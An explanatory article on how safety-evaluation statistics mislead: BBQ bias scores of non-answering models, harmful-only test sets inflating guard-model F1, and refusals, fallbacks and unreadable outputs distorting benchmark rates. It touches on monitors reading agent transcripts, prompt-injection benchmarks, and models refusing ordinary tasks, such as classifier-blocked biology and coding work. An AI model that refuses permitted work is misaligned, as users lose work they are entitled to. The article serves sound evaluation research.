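# Degenerate and misleading summary statistics in published AI safety evaluations

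## What a safety evaluation reports, and when its number says nothing

An AI safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves in situations where it could do harm. For example, it might test whether a chatbot repeats stereotypes, or whether a monitoring program detects an agent doing something it shouldn't. An evaluation can include tens of thousands of questions, but readers of the published result mostly see a few summary statistics. A summary statistic is one number, such as a mean or a rate, that stands for many test results. It usually carries information about the model, but sometimes it carries almost none, and readers can't tell which is the case from the number alone.

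*Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude models for social bias using BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. BBQ's bias score runs from −1 (answers that consistently go against stereotypes) to 1 (answers that consistently follow them), and 0 means no measured bias. Some of the models scored 0 because they weren't answering the questions at all, and Anthropic called these results "technically unbiased" and "completely useless". The team had taken the scores for progress until one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering.

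The formula explains how easily this can happen. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, wrote short scenes with two people in them, for instance a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club, and asked a question such as "Who was forgetful?" Half of the scenes give too little information to settle the matter, so the right answer is "unknown". The other half add a sentence that settles it. Every question also has a twin with the opposite sense ("Who was not forgetful?"). The bias score sets aside all the "unknown" answers, takes the share *b* of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype, and rescales it:

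- scenes with enough information: bias score = 2*b* − 1
- scenes with too little information: bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2*b* − 1)

Anthropic did not explain how its code handled the missing answers, but plenty of useless models can score zero this way. A model that picks at random does, since about half of the people it names will fit the stereotype by chance. A model that always names the older person also scores zero, because that answer fits the stereotype when the question is who was forgetful and contradicts it when the question is who wasn't, and the two cancel out. Parrish and colleagues described such a blanket preference as a kind of bias, though not the kind BBQ measures. Their paper, published two years before Anthropic's evaluation, also reported accuracy separately from the bias score, a check that Anthropic's evaluation lacked. It warned against taking a score near zero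 as proof that a model is unbiased.

### How a test becomes a number

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source program for running evaluations, divides an evaluation into three parts. A dataset holds the test items, each with an input (the prompt) and a target (the right answer, or guidance for grading). A solver sends the input to the model and collects the output. A scorer, or grader, scores each item by comparing the output with the target, by matching text or by asking another model to judge. The program then combines the item scores into one or two summary statistics.

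Choices at each step can change the final number even when the model stays the same. Anthropic found that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Grading choices matter too. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, an empty answer gets a zero by default, the same score as a wrong answer.

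The last step is to combine repeated results into one score. Suppose a test sends a model the same harmful request ten times, and the model complies twice. The mean compliance score for that item is 0.2, the majority-vote score is 0, and the score for whether the model ever complied is 1. All three are correct, but they measure different things. For this reason, *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to document which method they used. It also calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" and asks evaluators to keep the full logs of inputs and outputs. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, which is where Anthropic's team went wrong.

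### One monitor, 1,000 transcripts

Many safety tests ask a yes/no question about each item, and a small invented example is enough to define the usual statistics. A monitor reads 1,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work and flags the ones it considers harmful. Human reviewers have already labelled them all: 50 are harmful and 950 are benign. The base rate, meaning the share of items that are harmful, is therefore 5%. The four possible outcomes make up the confusion matrix:

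| | Monitor flags it | Monitor leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
| Benign | 19 false positives (FP) | 931 true negatives (TN) | 950 |

All the common statistics come from these four counts.

| Statistic | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all transcripts judged correctly | (TP + TN) / all = 961/1,000 | 96.1% |
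| Precision | Share of flagged transcripts that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) = 30/49 | 61.2% |
| Recall | Share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags | TP / (TP + FN) = 30/50 | 60.0% |
| Specificity | Share of benign transcripts that the monitor leaves alone | TN / (TN + FP) = 931/950 | 98.0% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 60/99 | 60.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | (60.0% + 98.0%) / 2 | 79.0% |

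So the same monitor is "96% accurate" and misses two in every five harmful transcripts. Someone who has to read every flagged transcript will care about precision, because 19 of the 49 are false alarms, while someone worried about harmful transcripts the monitor misses will want recall.

F1 combines precision and recall, and doesn't use true negatives. If the 931 true negatives became 93,100 and the other three counts stayed the same, F1 would remain 60.6% while accuracy rose to 99.96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so it gives the harmful and benign classes equal weight however many items each contains. A monitor that flags everything has 100% recall and 0% specificity, and one that flags nothing has the reverse, so both score 50%.

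The same arithmetic applies to the grader. Microsoft's *scorer metrics*, a documentation page on automated true/false graders, recommends comparing a grader's verdicts with human labels and computing accuracy, precision, recall and F1. It notes that accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. An evaluation with an automated grader has two confusion matrices, one for the model under test and one for the grader, and the grader's mistakes can put wrong counts in the model's matrix.

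### Logits, means and error bars

Some evaluations use the model's internal scores instead of its final answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before producing each one it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little. Researchers therefore usually report a logit gap, which is the logit of one answer token minus that of another. If the logit for "yes" is 2 higher than the logit for "no", the model gives "yes" about 7.4 times the probability of "no", because *e*² ≈ 7.4.

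The mean doesn't show how the scores are spread. Two items with gaps of +4 and −4 have a mean of zero, and so do two items with gaps of zero, but the model has a strong preference on both items in the first case and none in the second.

A standard error estimates how much a statistic would vary if the evaluators reran the test on a new sample with the same number of items. The standard deviation of the scores measures how far individual items lie from the mean, and it doesn't shrink as the test grows. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* lists both among Inspect's built-in functions, so reporting a standard error takes almost no extra programming.

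A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. The monitor's recall of 60% is based on 50 harmful transcripts, which gives it a standard error of about 7 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. With 5,000 harmful transcripts and the same recall, the interval would be roughly 59% to 61%. Neither interval accounts for mistakes in the labels or a test set that doesn't resemble real use.

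### Three kinds of fault

A statistic is degenerate when the test set or the formula fixes its value, or nearly fixes it, whatever the model does. For example, if someone tests the monitor on only the 50 harmful transcripts, every transcript it flags is harmful, so its precision would be 100% even if it flagged transcripts at random.

You can catch this by working out what a model that ignores its input would score. The scores for flagging everything, flagging nothing and flagging at random take a few minutes to calculate by hand. If one of them is about the same as the real model's score, that score is no evidence that the model can tell harmful from benign. On the full set of 1,000 transcripts, a monitor that flags nothing has an accuracy of 95.0%, against 96.1% for the real one. The difference is 11 transcripts, which is the 30 the real monitor caught minus its 19 false alarms. Their balanced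 accuracies are 50% and 79%, a gap worth reporting. This example is invented, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the same check to a published test of whether models recognise unsafe agent behaviour, and found that answering "unsafe" every time beat five of 21 real models on F1.

A misleading statistic depends on the model, but people use it to support a claim it doesn't support. BBQ's bias score is misleading rather than degenerate, because it varies between models. When Parrish and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, up to 77% of its errors on questions with too little information to answer matched the stereotype, and its bias scores reflected this. Anthropic mistakenly read a score of zero as "unbiased", when not answering would explain the score equally well.

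The same pattern, which Manduru and Domeniconi (2025) call "vacuous neutrality", turned up in small open models. Their paper, *Beyond Bias Scores*, ran BBQ on nine models with roughly 0.5 to 5 billion parameters. On a scale from −100% to 100%, all nine had bias scores within about 15 points of zero, and the Qwen models clustered close to it. But on the scenes with too little information, the Qwen models had an F1 of only about 16%, while Phi-3.5-Mini, which also had low bias scores, got over 90%. The Qwen result is suspiciously close to the 16.7% a model would get by always picking the same letter out of three, if the letters are equally often correct and F1 is averaged over them. Manduru and Domeniconi found that one of the Qwen models leaned heavily on a single option.

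Correlations can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues compared how well models recognise benign agent records with how reliably they avoid carrying out harmful tasks. Across seven models the rank correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models it was +0.02. The calculation for the first seven was correct, but seven models were too few to support a claim about models in general. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Wang and colleagues follow a principle from the literature on test validity, that a score is valid only for a particular interpretation and use.

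Some papers also report sound statistics without the information readers need to interpret them. A recall of 60% is a much less precise estimate when it comes from 50 harmful transcripts than from 5,000, so readers can't tell how precise it is unless the paper reports the count.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 avoids this fault on BBQ by reporting accuracy as well as bias scores. Mythos 5.1 was right on 89.9% of the questions with enough information and 100% of those with too little, with bias scores of −0.91% and 0.03% respectively. The accuracy figures show that the model was answering the questions, so its low bias scores can't be explained by a failure to answer.

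The accuracy figures also help readers interpret the bias scores. An older model in the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 5, had a bias score of 0.55% on the scenes with too little information, which looks negligible. Its accuracy there was 98.6%, so it got 1.4% of the questions wrong. If Anthropic used the published formula, 2*b* − 1 is 0.55/1.4, or about 0.39, so *b*, the share of errors that followed the stereotype, is about 70%. A model that got 55% of these questions wrong, with its errors split almost evenly between following and opposing the stereotype, would have the same bias score, and a reader could not tell the two models apart without the accuracy column.

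None of these faults shows that a paper's conclusion is false. Suppose a paper reports only that the monitor is 96.1% accurate, and concludes that it can pick out harmful transcripts. That's poor evidence, since a monitor that flags nothing is almost as accurate. The conclusion is still right, because 61.2% of the flagged transcripts are harmful, about 12 times the base rate. A critic who spots the problem has shown that the paper needs a different number, which may well be available from its own data. Similarly, Anthropic's zeros didn't prove that the models had a hidden bias. They gave no evidence either way, and the team had to get the models to answer before it could learn anything about their bias.

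## Which answers were counted: refusals, invalid outputs and missing results

The first check on a published rate is to reconstruct its denominator and compare it with the number of items in the test set. If the two differ, some items dropped out, and the evaluators' decision about those items may have affected the rate more than the model's behavior did.

Suppose that for 10 of the 20 harmful transcripts the monitor missed, out of 50, its output broke off early and the scoring program found no verdict. Dropping those 10 transcripts gives a recall of 30/40, or 75%, while counting them as misses gives 30/50, or 60%. If a person reads every transcript that comes back without a verdict, the monitor and the reader together catch 40 of the 50 harmful ones, or 80%.

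The general version needs three counts: *N* items in the test, *V* items whose output the scorer could read, and *S* good results among those *V*.

- score among valid outputs = *S* / *V*
- lowest possible score = *S* / *N* (every invalid output counts as bad)
- highest possible score = (*S* + *N* − *V*) / *N* (every invalid output counts as good)

The ratio *V*/*N* is the valid-output coverage. The lowest and highest possible scores always differ by one minus the coverage, so the treatment of invalid outputs can change the score by at most 5 percentage points at 95% coverage and 60 at 40% coverage.

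### Claude Fable 5 in second place and in 94th

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Flagged prompts never reached the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, evaluators using the API got a refusal for each flagged prompt. They could score the refusal as a failure or turn on a fallback that sent the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

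The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The model got 93.18% with the fallback on, which ranked second, and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which ranked 94th. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) says the company used the fallback because refusals were so common, especially on questions about biology and cybersecurity.

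The 93.18% is how often the two models together give a customer a right answer, and the 55.56% is how often Fable 5 does when it is the only model in use. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, but together they narrow it down. If both come from the same run, Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the questions correctly, Opus 4.8 answered another 37.62% correctly, and one or the other got the remaining 6.82% wrong. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions that reached it was therefore between 89% (55.56 of every 62.38), if it made all the errors, and 100%, if Opus 4.8 made them all. So Fable 5 did very well on those questions, and its fall to 94th place came from the classifiers. The range covers only the questions that reached it, which probably contained less biology than the full set.

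A broad average can hide the effect of counting refusals as failures. Vals AI's overall index, which combines several benchmarks, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals were scored this way.

Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, published the blended figures. It ranked Fable 5 first on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8. It also disclosed that the fallback, Opus 4.8, had handled 9% of the questions, so anywhere from 0 to 9 of the 53 points could have come from Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 answered those questions at its usual success rate of just under 46%, it contributed about 4 points, and Fable 5 would still lead with about 49%. If it answered all of them correctly, Fable 5 would have 44%, slightly less than Opus 4.8.

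A fallback score is degenerate when a model's classifiers block every task, because it then measures only the fallback model. Fable 5's classifiers blocked every task in ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, so its score with the fallback on would be an Opus 4.8 score. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, gives scores of 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8 and 84% to 93% for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

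Vals AI's later report on a successor model, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), is better because it includes the counts. It gives a score of 22.90% on SRE Bench (60 of 262 tasks), with fallback models helping on 195 tasks. Counting those 195 as failures lowers the score to 10.69% (28 of 262). Fable 5.1 therefore succeeded on 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, or 42%. The same run supports scores of 11%, 23% and 42%, and readers can calculate the third only because Vals AI reported how many tasks used a fallback.

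Refusals also affect the results of safety tests, but the direction of the effect depends on what the test measures. A refusal is a good result in a test of whether a model helps with harmful requests. But if the test measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon, scoring refusals as failures makes the model look less capable than it is, and anyone who got around the classifier could use the capability the test missed.

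### Invalid outputs on InjecAgent

Some outputs are neither answers nor refusals. InjecAgent tests whether an AI agent with tools can resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. If the agent's reply doesn't follow the required format, the scorer can't determine what the agent was trying to do. The benchmark's usual score excludes those replies.

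Wang and colleagues ran 300 InjecAgent items on 22 models and found that valid-output coverage ranged from 38.7% to 100%. The usual score is therefore a conditional figure. It measures how often a model resisted the attack, given that it produced a reply the scorer could read. They also computed both bounds for every model. Five of the models show how much can depend on this:

| Model | Valid outputs | Robustness among valid outputs | Invalid outputs counted as successful attacks | Invalid outputs counted as safe |
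|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 253 of 300 | 31.2% | 26.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 of 300 | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| o3-mini | 300 of 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 274 of 300 | 98.9% | 90.3% | 99.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave 116 valid replies and resisted the attack in 37 of them, so its conditional score is 37/116, or 31.9%. If all 184 invalid replies were successful attacks, its score would be 37/300, or 12.3%. If all of them were safe, it would be (37 + 184)/300, or 73.7%.

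The bounds also show which comparisons are secure. The two Llama models look equally weak at about 31%, but the data can't show which is more robust. GPT-4.1-nano beats o3-mini on the conditional score but could be almost 10 points behind it. DeepSeek-R1 beats o3-mini even if every one of its invalid replies was a successful attack.

Using the conditional score as an estimate for all 300 items assumes that the invalid replies would have turned out like the valid ones. Wang and colleagues found a reason to doubt this. Coverage had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the models' scores on general knowledge tests, so weaker models tended to lose more items. Invalid replies could also be more common on harder items, but the coverage figures alone aren't enough to tell.

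The bounds are wide because they rest on no assumptions. Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis with each treatment of the invalid replies to see how much the choice mattered. For example, after adjusting for general knowledge, InjecAgent's correlation with success on ordinary tasks was 0.16 when they left out invalid replies, 0.09 when they counted them as safe and 0.30 when they counted them as attacks. The choice changed none of the paper's qualitative conclusions.

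A minimum rate of valid outputs can also exclude whole models. For R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe, Wang and colleagues required 90% valid outputs. Qwen3-32B failed because 21% of its outputs were unreadable, and in a later extension GPT-5 failed with 20.1% valid verdicts. A minimum like this is sensible, but the resulting table covers only models that can follow the output format, and a reader who doesn't know about the rule might wonder why GPT-5 is missing.

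### Uncertain verdicts, disputed labels and lost files

When a detector can answer "uncertain", evaluators have to decide how to count those answers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs that look for made-up references in academic papers. One of them, the team's own bibtex-updater, reached a verdict on 86% of entries. It caught 99.2% of the bad references when undecided entries were left out, and 82.0% when they were counted as "valid reference". The false positive rate hardly changed (5.6% against 5.1%). The main results table uses the lower detection figure for bibtex-updater but leaves out the language models' uncertain verdicts. Kim and colleagues disclose this, and it counts against their own tool, but the table's rows are still scored under two different rules.

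Technical failures can look like a change in behaviour. On a second test set in the same study, DeepSeek-R1's false positive rate was 30 points lower than on the first, while the rates of the other language models tested without tools changed by no more than about 8 points. The lower rate was based on only 651 of 831 entries, because the other 180 returned API errors. The model may really have done better on the second set, but the 180 entries would have to be rerun to find out.

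Human or automated labellers sometimes can't agree on how to label an answer. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected four models' answers to risky questions in Chinese, 37,660 in total, and labelled each one safe, unsafe or disputed. Their unsafe-response rate leaves out the disputed answers. There were only 465 of these, so the overall rate of 19.0% would fall to 18.8% if they were all counted as safe and rise to 20.0% if they were all counted as unsafe.

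But 365 of the 465 came from two of the 21 attack methods, both of which use encoded text. When the attack asked the model to write its answer in code, 1,750 answers were safe, 187 unsafe and 215 disputed. The published rule excludes disputed answers, which gives an unsafe rate of 187/1,937, or 9.7%. Counting them as unsafe gives 402/2,152, or 18.7%, nearly twice as much. The disputed count therefore needs to accompany the rate for that attack, but not the overall rate.

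Yang and colleagues also counted three empty responses as safe, reasoning that an empty response gives no harmful help. Three responses out of 37,660 are too few to matter, but the same rule would give a perfect score to a model that never answered, as happened with Anthropic's BBQ results.

Missing result files can also distort an average. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a model to refuse political manipulation and tested many saved versions of it on three harmfulness benchmarks. An audit of their own results found 112 missing refusal-score files for one benchmark and 109 for each of the other two. Their script averaged whichever scores were present. For example, the unsafe-response rates they quote from an earlier method are 9.14% on HarmBench, 0.32% on StrongREJECT and 7.35% on WildJailbreak, which average 5.6%. The same model would average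 8.2% without the StrongREJECT file and 4.7% without the WildJailbreak file. After the audit, they showed results based on the refusal average only where all the required scores existed.

A second problem in the same code can't be repaired. The program recorded a refusal if it found a particular phrase in the grader's output. If the output was garbled, the program recorded "not a refusal" and didn't log the failure. This lowers the measured refusal rate, which makes a model look worse on harmful requests and better on harmless ones. The affected items stayed in the denominator, so counting items wouldn't reveal the problem, and finding it would require a log of unreadable outputs.

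### Safe, or unable to act

An evaluation can count a harmless result as a success even though the model did nothing to avoid harm. This is a particular problem for agents, because an agent that can't operate a payment screen will never make an unauthorised payment.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test to distinguish caution from incompetence in agents that operate a phone. They recorded agents using more than 130 apps on real Android phones and selected 700 moments when the next action could be unsafe. In one example, the user has asked for a song and the screen shows a subscription page. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscribe button. They gave each model the user's request, the recent history and the current screen, and the model proposed one action. If that action matched neither the safe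 option nor the unsafe one, such as a tap on an irrelevant part of the screen, they classed it as failing to do anything useful.

Every case falls into exactly one of the three groups, so the rates add up to 100%:

- safe rate = safe actions / all cases
- unsafe rate = unsafe actions / all cases
- no-useful-action rate = remaining cases / all cases
- harmlessness = 1 − unsafe rate = safe rate + no-useful-action rate
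- conditional safety = safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions)

The main analysis used the 684 cases that a program could score. Here are four of the eight models, with the harmlessness column worked out from the unsafe rate:

| Model | Success on ordinary phone tasks | Safe | Unsafe | No useful action | Harmlessness | Conditional safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% | 85.7% |
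| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 65.2% | 31.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM took the safe action in only 19% of cases, against Gemini's 62%, yet it scored slightly higher on harmlessness. On a harder subset of 102 cases, AutoGLM took no relevant action, so its harmlessness was 100% and its conditional safety was undefined (0/0).

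To make some of the models less capable, Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots from 200 cases. The unsafe rate fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, which counts as an improvement on the harmlessness measure, but the average no-useful-action rate rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

Across the eight models, success on ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.906 with the share of cases in which the model took any relevant action, safe or unsafe, but at only 0.239 with conditional safety. Tang and colleagues conclude that failing to act mostly reflects weak general ability, and that general ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices.

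The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends heavily on AutoGLM. Without that model, the correlations recalculated from the published table are 0.79 for relevant action and 0.71 for conditional safety. AutoGLM is by far the weakest model on ordinary tasks, and its conditional safety of 66.7% is based only on the 28.5% of cases in which it did anything relevant. As with InjecAgent, this is a conditional score with low coverage, and here it largely determines a headline correlation. MobileAgent 3.5 is better evidence for the second conclusion, since it matches Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary tasks but is far behind it on conditional safety.

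The no-useful-action group also reflects factors other than inability. When Tang and colleagues changed the instructions about when to ask permission, Claude Opus 4.6's no-useful-action rate rose from 38.0% to 51.5%. The group also includes 98 outputs, out of 2,390, in which a model asked the user what to do when the expected safe action was something else. Counting all 98 as safe raised each model's safe rate by at most 4.8 points and didn't change the ranking on that rate.

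AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out multi-step harmful tasks, has the same ambiguity. Its score depends on how much of the harmful task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, which gave only 116 valid replies on InjecAgent, had the highest AgentHarm safety score (0.89) of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared across benchmarks. It may have refused many of the harmful tasks, or tried them and failed. AgentHarm's scorer records refusals separately, so publishing the refusal rate alongside the safety score would help distinguish the two.

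### When it is right to leave answers out

Leaving items out is reasonable when the claim is only about the items that remain. Tessl, a software company, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both had completed, and Fable 5 led by 92.9 points to 92.0. Tessl disclosed that it had excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. The comparison is fair for quality on tasks both models will do, but it isn't enough for a customer to choose between them. If the refusals counted as zero, Fable 5 would average 90.3 over 943 tasks, and Opus 4.8 would overtake it by averaging more than about 32 points on the 26 extra tasks.

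The comparison has to use the same items for every model. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, separately compared models on the tasks Fable 5 had completed without the fallback. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Comparing Fable 5's 22.8% with another model's score on the full test would have confused differences in ability with differences in task difficulty.

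Published subgroup results should also be consistent with the overall result. Fable 5's pass rate on Agents' Last Exam was 17.6% on tasks where the fallback was used and 22.0% overall. Given the pass rate on the remaining tasks, these figures are consistent if the fallback was used on about 15% of tasks. But the reported refusal rate was about 35%, which would give an overall pass rate of 21.0%. The 15% and 35% are probably measures of different things, and a table of task counts would resolve the discrepancy.

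Even a comparison limited to shared items can be unreliable if the few that remain are unusual. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one drug-development benchmark. Refusals depended on the subject, with the model almost always refusing work on pathogens and never refusing questions about zebrafish or mice. LatchBio said this made it hard to measure the difference between Fable 5.1 and the earlier Opus 5, and mostly described individual tasks instead. The refusal rate also varied with the software around the model. On one benchmark, it was 49.3% in one agent program and 16.8% in another.

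Evaluators who exclude items need to report how many they excluded for each model, why, and the setup that produced the refusals or errors. Their claim should state which items were counted, as in "of the tasks it attempted, the model passed 42%". They should also give the test date, because the setup can change. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that Fable 5's score on a software engineering test fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%, after Anthropic added a classifier that sent more coding requests to Opus 4.8.

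## Test sets that contain only one class

After checking which items a rate counts, a reader needs to check how many are harmful and how many are benign. Several well-known safety test sets contain only harmful items, and a few contain only benign ones. Half of the confusion matrix is then zero whatever the model does, but some of the usual formulas still give a number.

The monitor from the 1,000-transcript example behaves identically in all three columns below. Only the transcripts in the test differ.

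| Statistic | 50 harmful and 950 benign | 50 harmful only | 950 benign only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 61.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Recall | 60.0% | 60.0% | undefined |
| Specificity | 98.0% | undefined | 98.0% |
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 60.0% | 98.0% |
| F1 | 60.6% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.0% | undefined | undefined |

Deleting the benign transcripts lifts F1 by more than 14 points and makes precision perfect. With no benign items there can be no false positives (FP) and no true negatives (TN), so the formulas shrink. Writing *R* for recall:

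- precision = TP / (TP + 0) = 100%, as soon as the monitor flags one item
- accuracy = (TP + 0) / (TP + FN) = *R*
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + 0 + FN) = 2*R* / (1 + *R*)
- specificity = 0 / 0, which is undefined

AUROC is undefined too, because it compares a random harmful item with a random benign one.

A harmful-only test set can't produce false positives, so precision is 100% for any monitor that flags anything. Accuracy and F1 depend only on recall, so a table of precision, recall, accuracy and F1 contains a single measurement. A monitor that flags everything scores 100% on all four, and one that flags each example with 50% probability gets an F1 of about 67%.

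F1 is also higher than recall unless recall is 0% or 100%. The gap is widest, at 17 points, when recall is about 41%. F1 shrinks the differences between strong monitors, so recalls of 90% and 98% become F1 scores of 94.7% and 99.0%. F1 ranks the models in the same order as recall does, and a reader can recover the recall with *R* = F1 / (2 − F1).

### Benign-only sets, and monitors that flag nothing

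On a benign-only test set, accuracy equals specificity, so it is still informative. F1 is useless because it is 0 if the monitor raises any false alarms and undefined (0/0) if it raises none. Software that replaces 0/0 with 0 gives a monitor with no false alarms the same score as one that flags every input.

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025) avoids this by reporting the true negative rate (specificity) on seven datasets with no harmful examples. It tested guard models, which label prompts, responses or agent records as safe or unsafe. One guard, WildGuard, averaged 98.67%, with 100% on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. That 100% was easy to get because maths problems look nothing like harmful requests.

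Precision is also 0/0 when a monitor flags nothing, even if the test set contains both classes. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (Velarde, Weichert et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier that flags none of 1,000 items, 100 of which are positive. The paper marks its precision and F1 as impossible to compute. Whether F1 can be computed depends on the formula. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is undefined because precision is undefined, but 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives 0/100, or 0, which is a fair score for a classifier that missed every positive.

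When precision, recall or F1 is undefined, the Python library scikit-learn returns 0 by default and issues a warning, which won't appear in a published table. A published precision of 0 can therefore mean either that every flag was a false alarm or that there were no flags. For balanced accuracy, scikit-learn averages recall over only the classes present. On a test set with only harmful examples, a classifier that flags everything therefore scores 100%, although balanced accuracy is meant to give 50% to any classifier that always gives the same answer. For AUROC, older versions stop with an error and recent ones return "not a number".

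### Harmful-only sets inside an average F1

Comparisons of guard models often use a dozen public test sets, and the papers don't always say which ones contain benign items. *AprielGuard* (2025) makes this clear by reporting recall for sets with only harmful items and F1 for mixed ones. Its harmful-only sets include HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and violence. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) also describes HarmBench as containing only harmful queries and reports accuracy on it, which equals recall when every item is harmful.

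Other papers give F1 for these two sets and average it with F1 from mixed sets. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the guard of that name, did this with five public benchmarks, three of them mixed. The fourth column below is recalculated from its published scores:

| Guard | F1, SimpleSafetyTests | F1, HarmBench | Average F1, three mixed sets | Published average, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
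| WildGuard | 99.5 | 98.9 | 77.4 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.4 | 84.6 |
| Aegis-Guard-P | 99.0 | 70.5 | 76.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama Guard | 93.0 | 67.2 | 70.5 | 74.4 |

WildGuard ranks first with or without the harmful-only sets, but its lead over Aegis-Guard-P falls from 6.1 points to 0.6 when they are excluded. Llama Guard 2 beats the original Llama Guard by 2.6 points on the published average but trails it by 5.5 on the mixed sets.

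That doesn't make the original Llama Guard better. The HarmBench scores imply that it caught about 51% of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 2 about 89%, which is a large and real difference. Llama Guard 2 also leads by 70.9 to 56.0 on WildGuard's own test set, which contains both harmful and harmless prompts. But two of the test sets in the average measure only recall, and the average counts them as if they also measured false alarms.

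You can check the conversion from F1 to recall on SimpleSafetyTests, because recall on 100 prompts has to be a whole percentage. Llama Guard 2's F1 of 95.8 corresponds to 92 prompts caught, and *AprielGuard* reports Llama Guard 2's recall on the same set as 0.92. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 46 of the 100 prompts, but its F1 in the WildGuard table is 63.0, which looks mediocre but passable.

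The practice continues. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) tested two guards of their own, called Polyglot, against four public ones. Their average for English prompts covers seven sets, two of which, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts. Removing those two does not change the order of the six guards, and the larger Polyglot guard remains about one point behind the leader, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. But its lead over Llama Guard 4 grows from 13 points to 18, so including the harmful-only sets understated that lead.

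*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages F1 over several multilingual sets, including MultiJail, which consists of 315 unsafe prompts and their translations. Its guard, BabelGuard-7B, scored 0.85 on MultiJail, and PolyGuard-Qwen, the existing guard with the highest average, scored 0.78. The implied recalls are about 0.74 and 0.64, so a 10-point gap in recall appears as a 7-point gap in F1. BabelGuard-7B still leads on average F1 when MultiJail is excluded.

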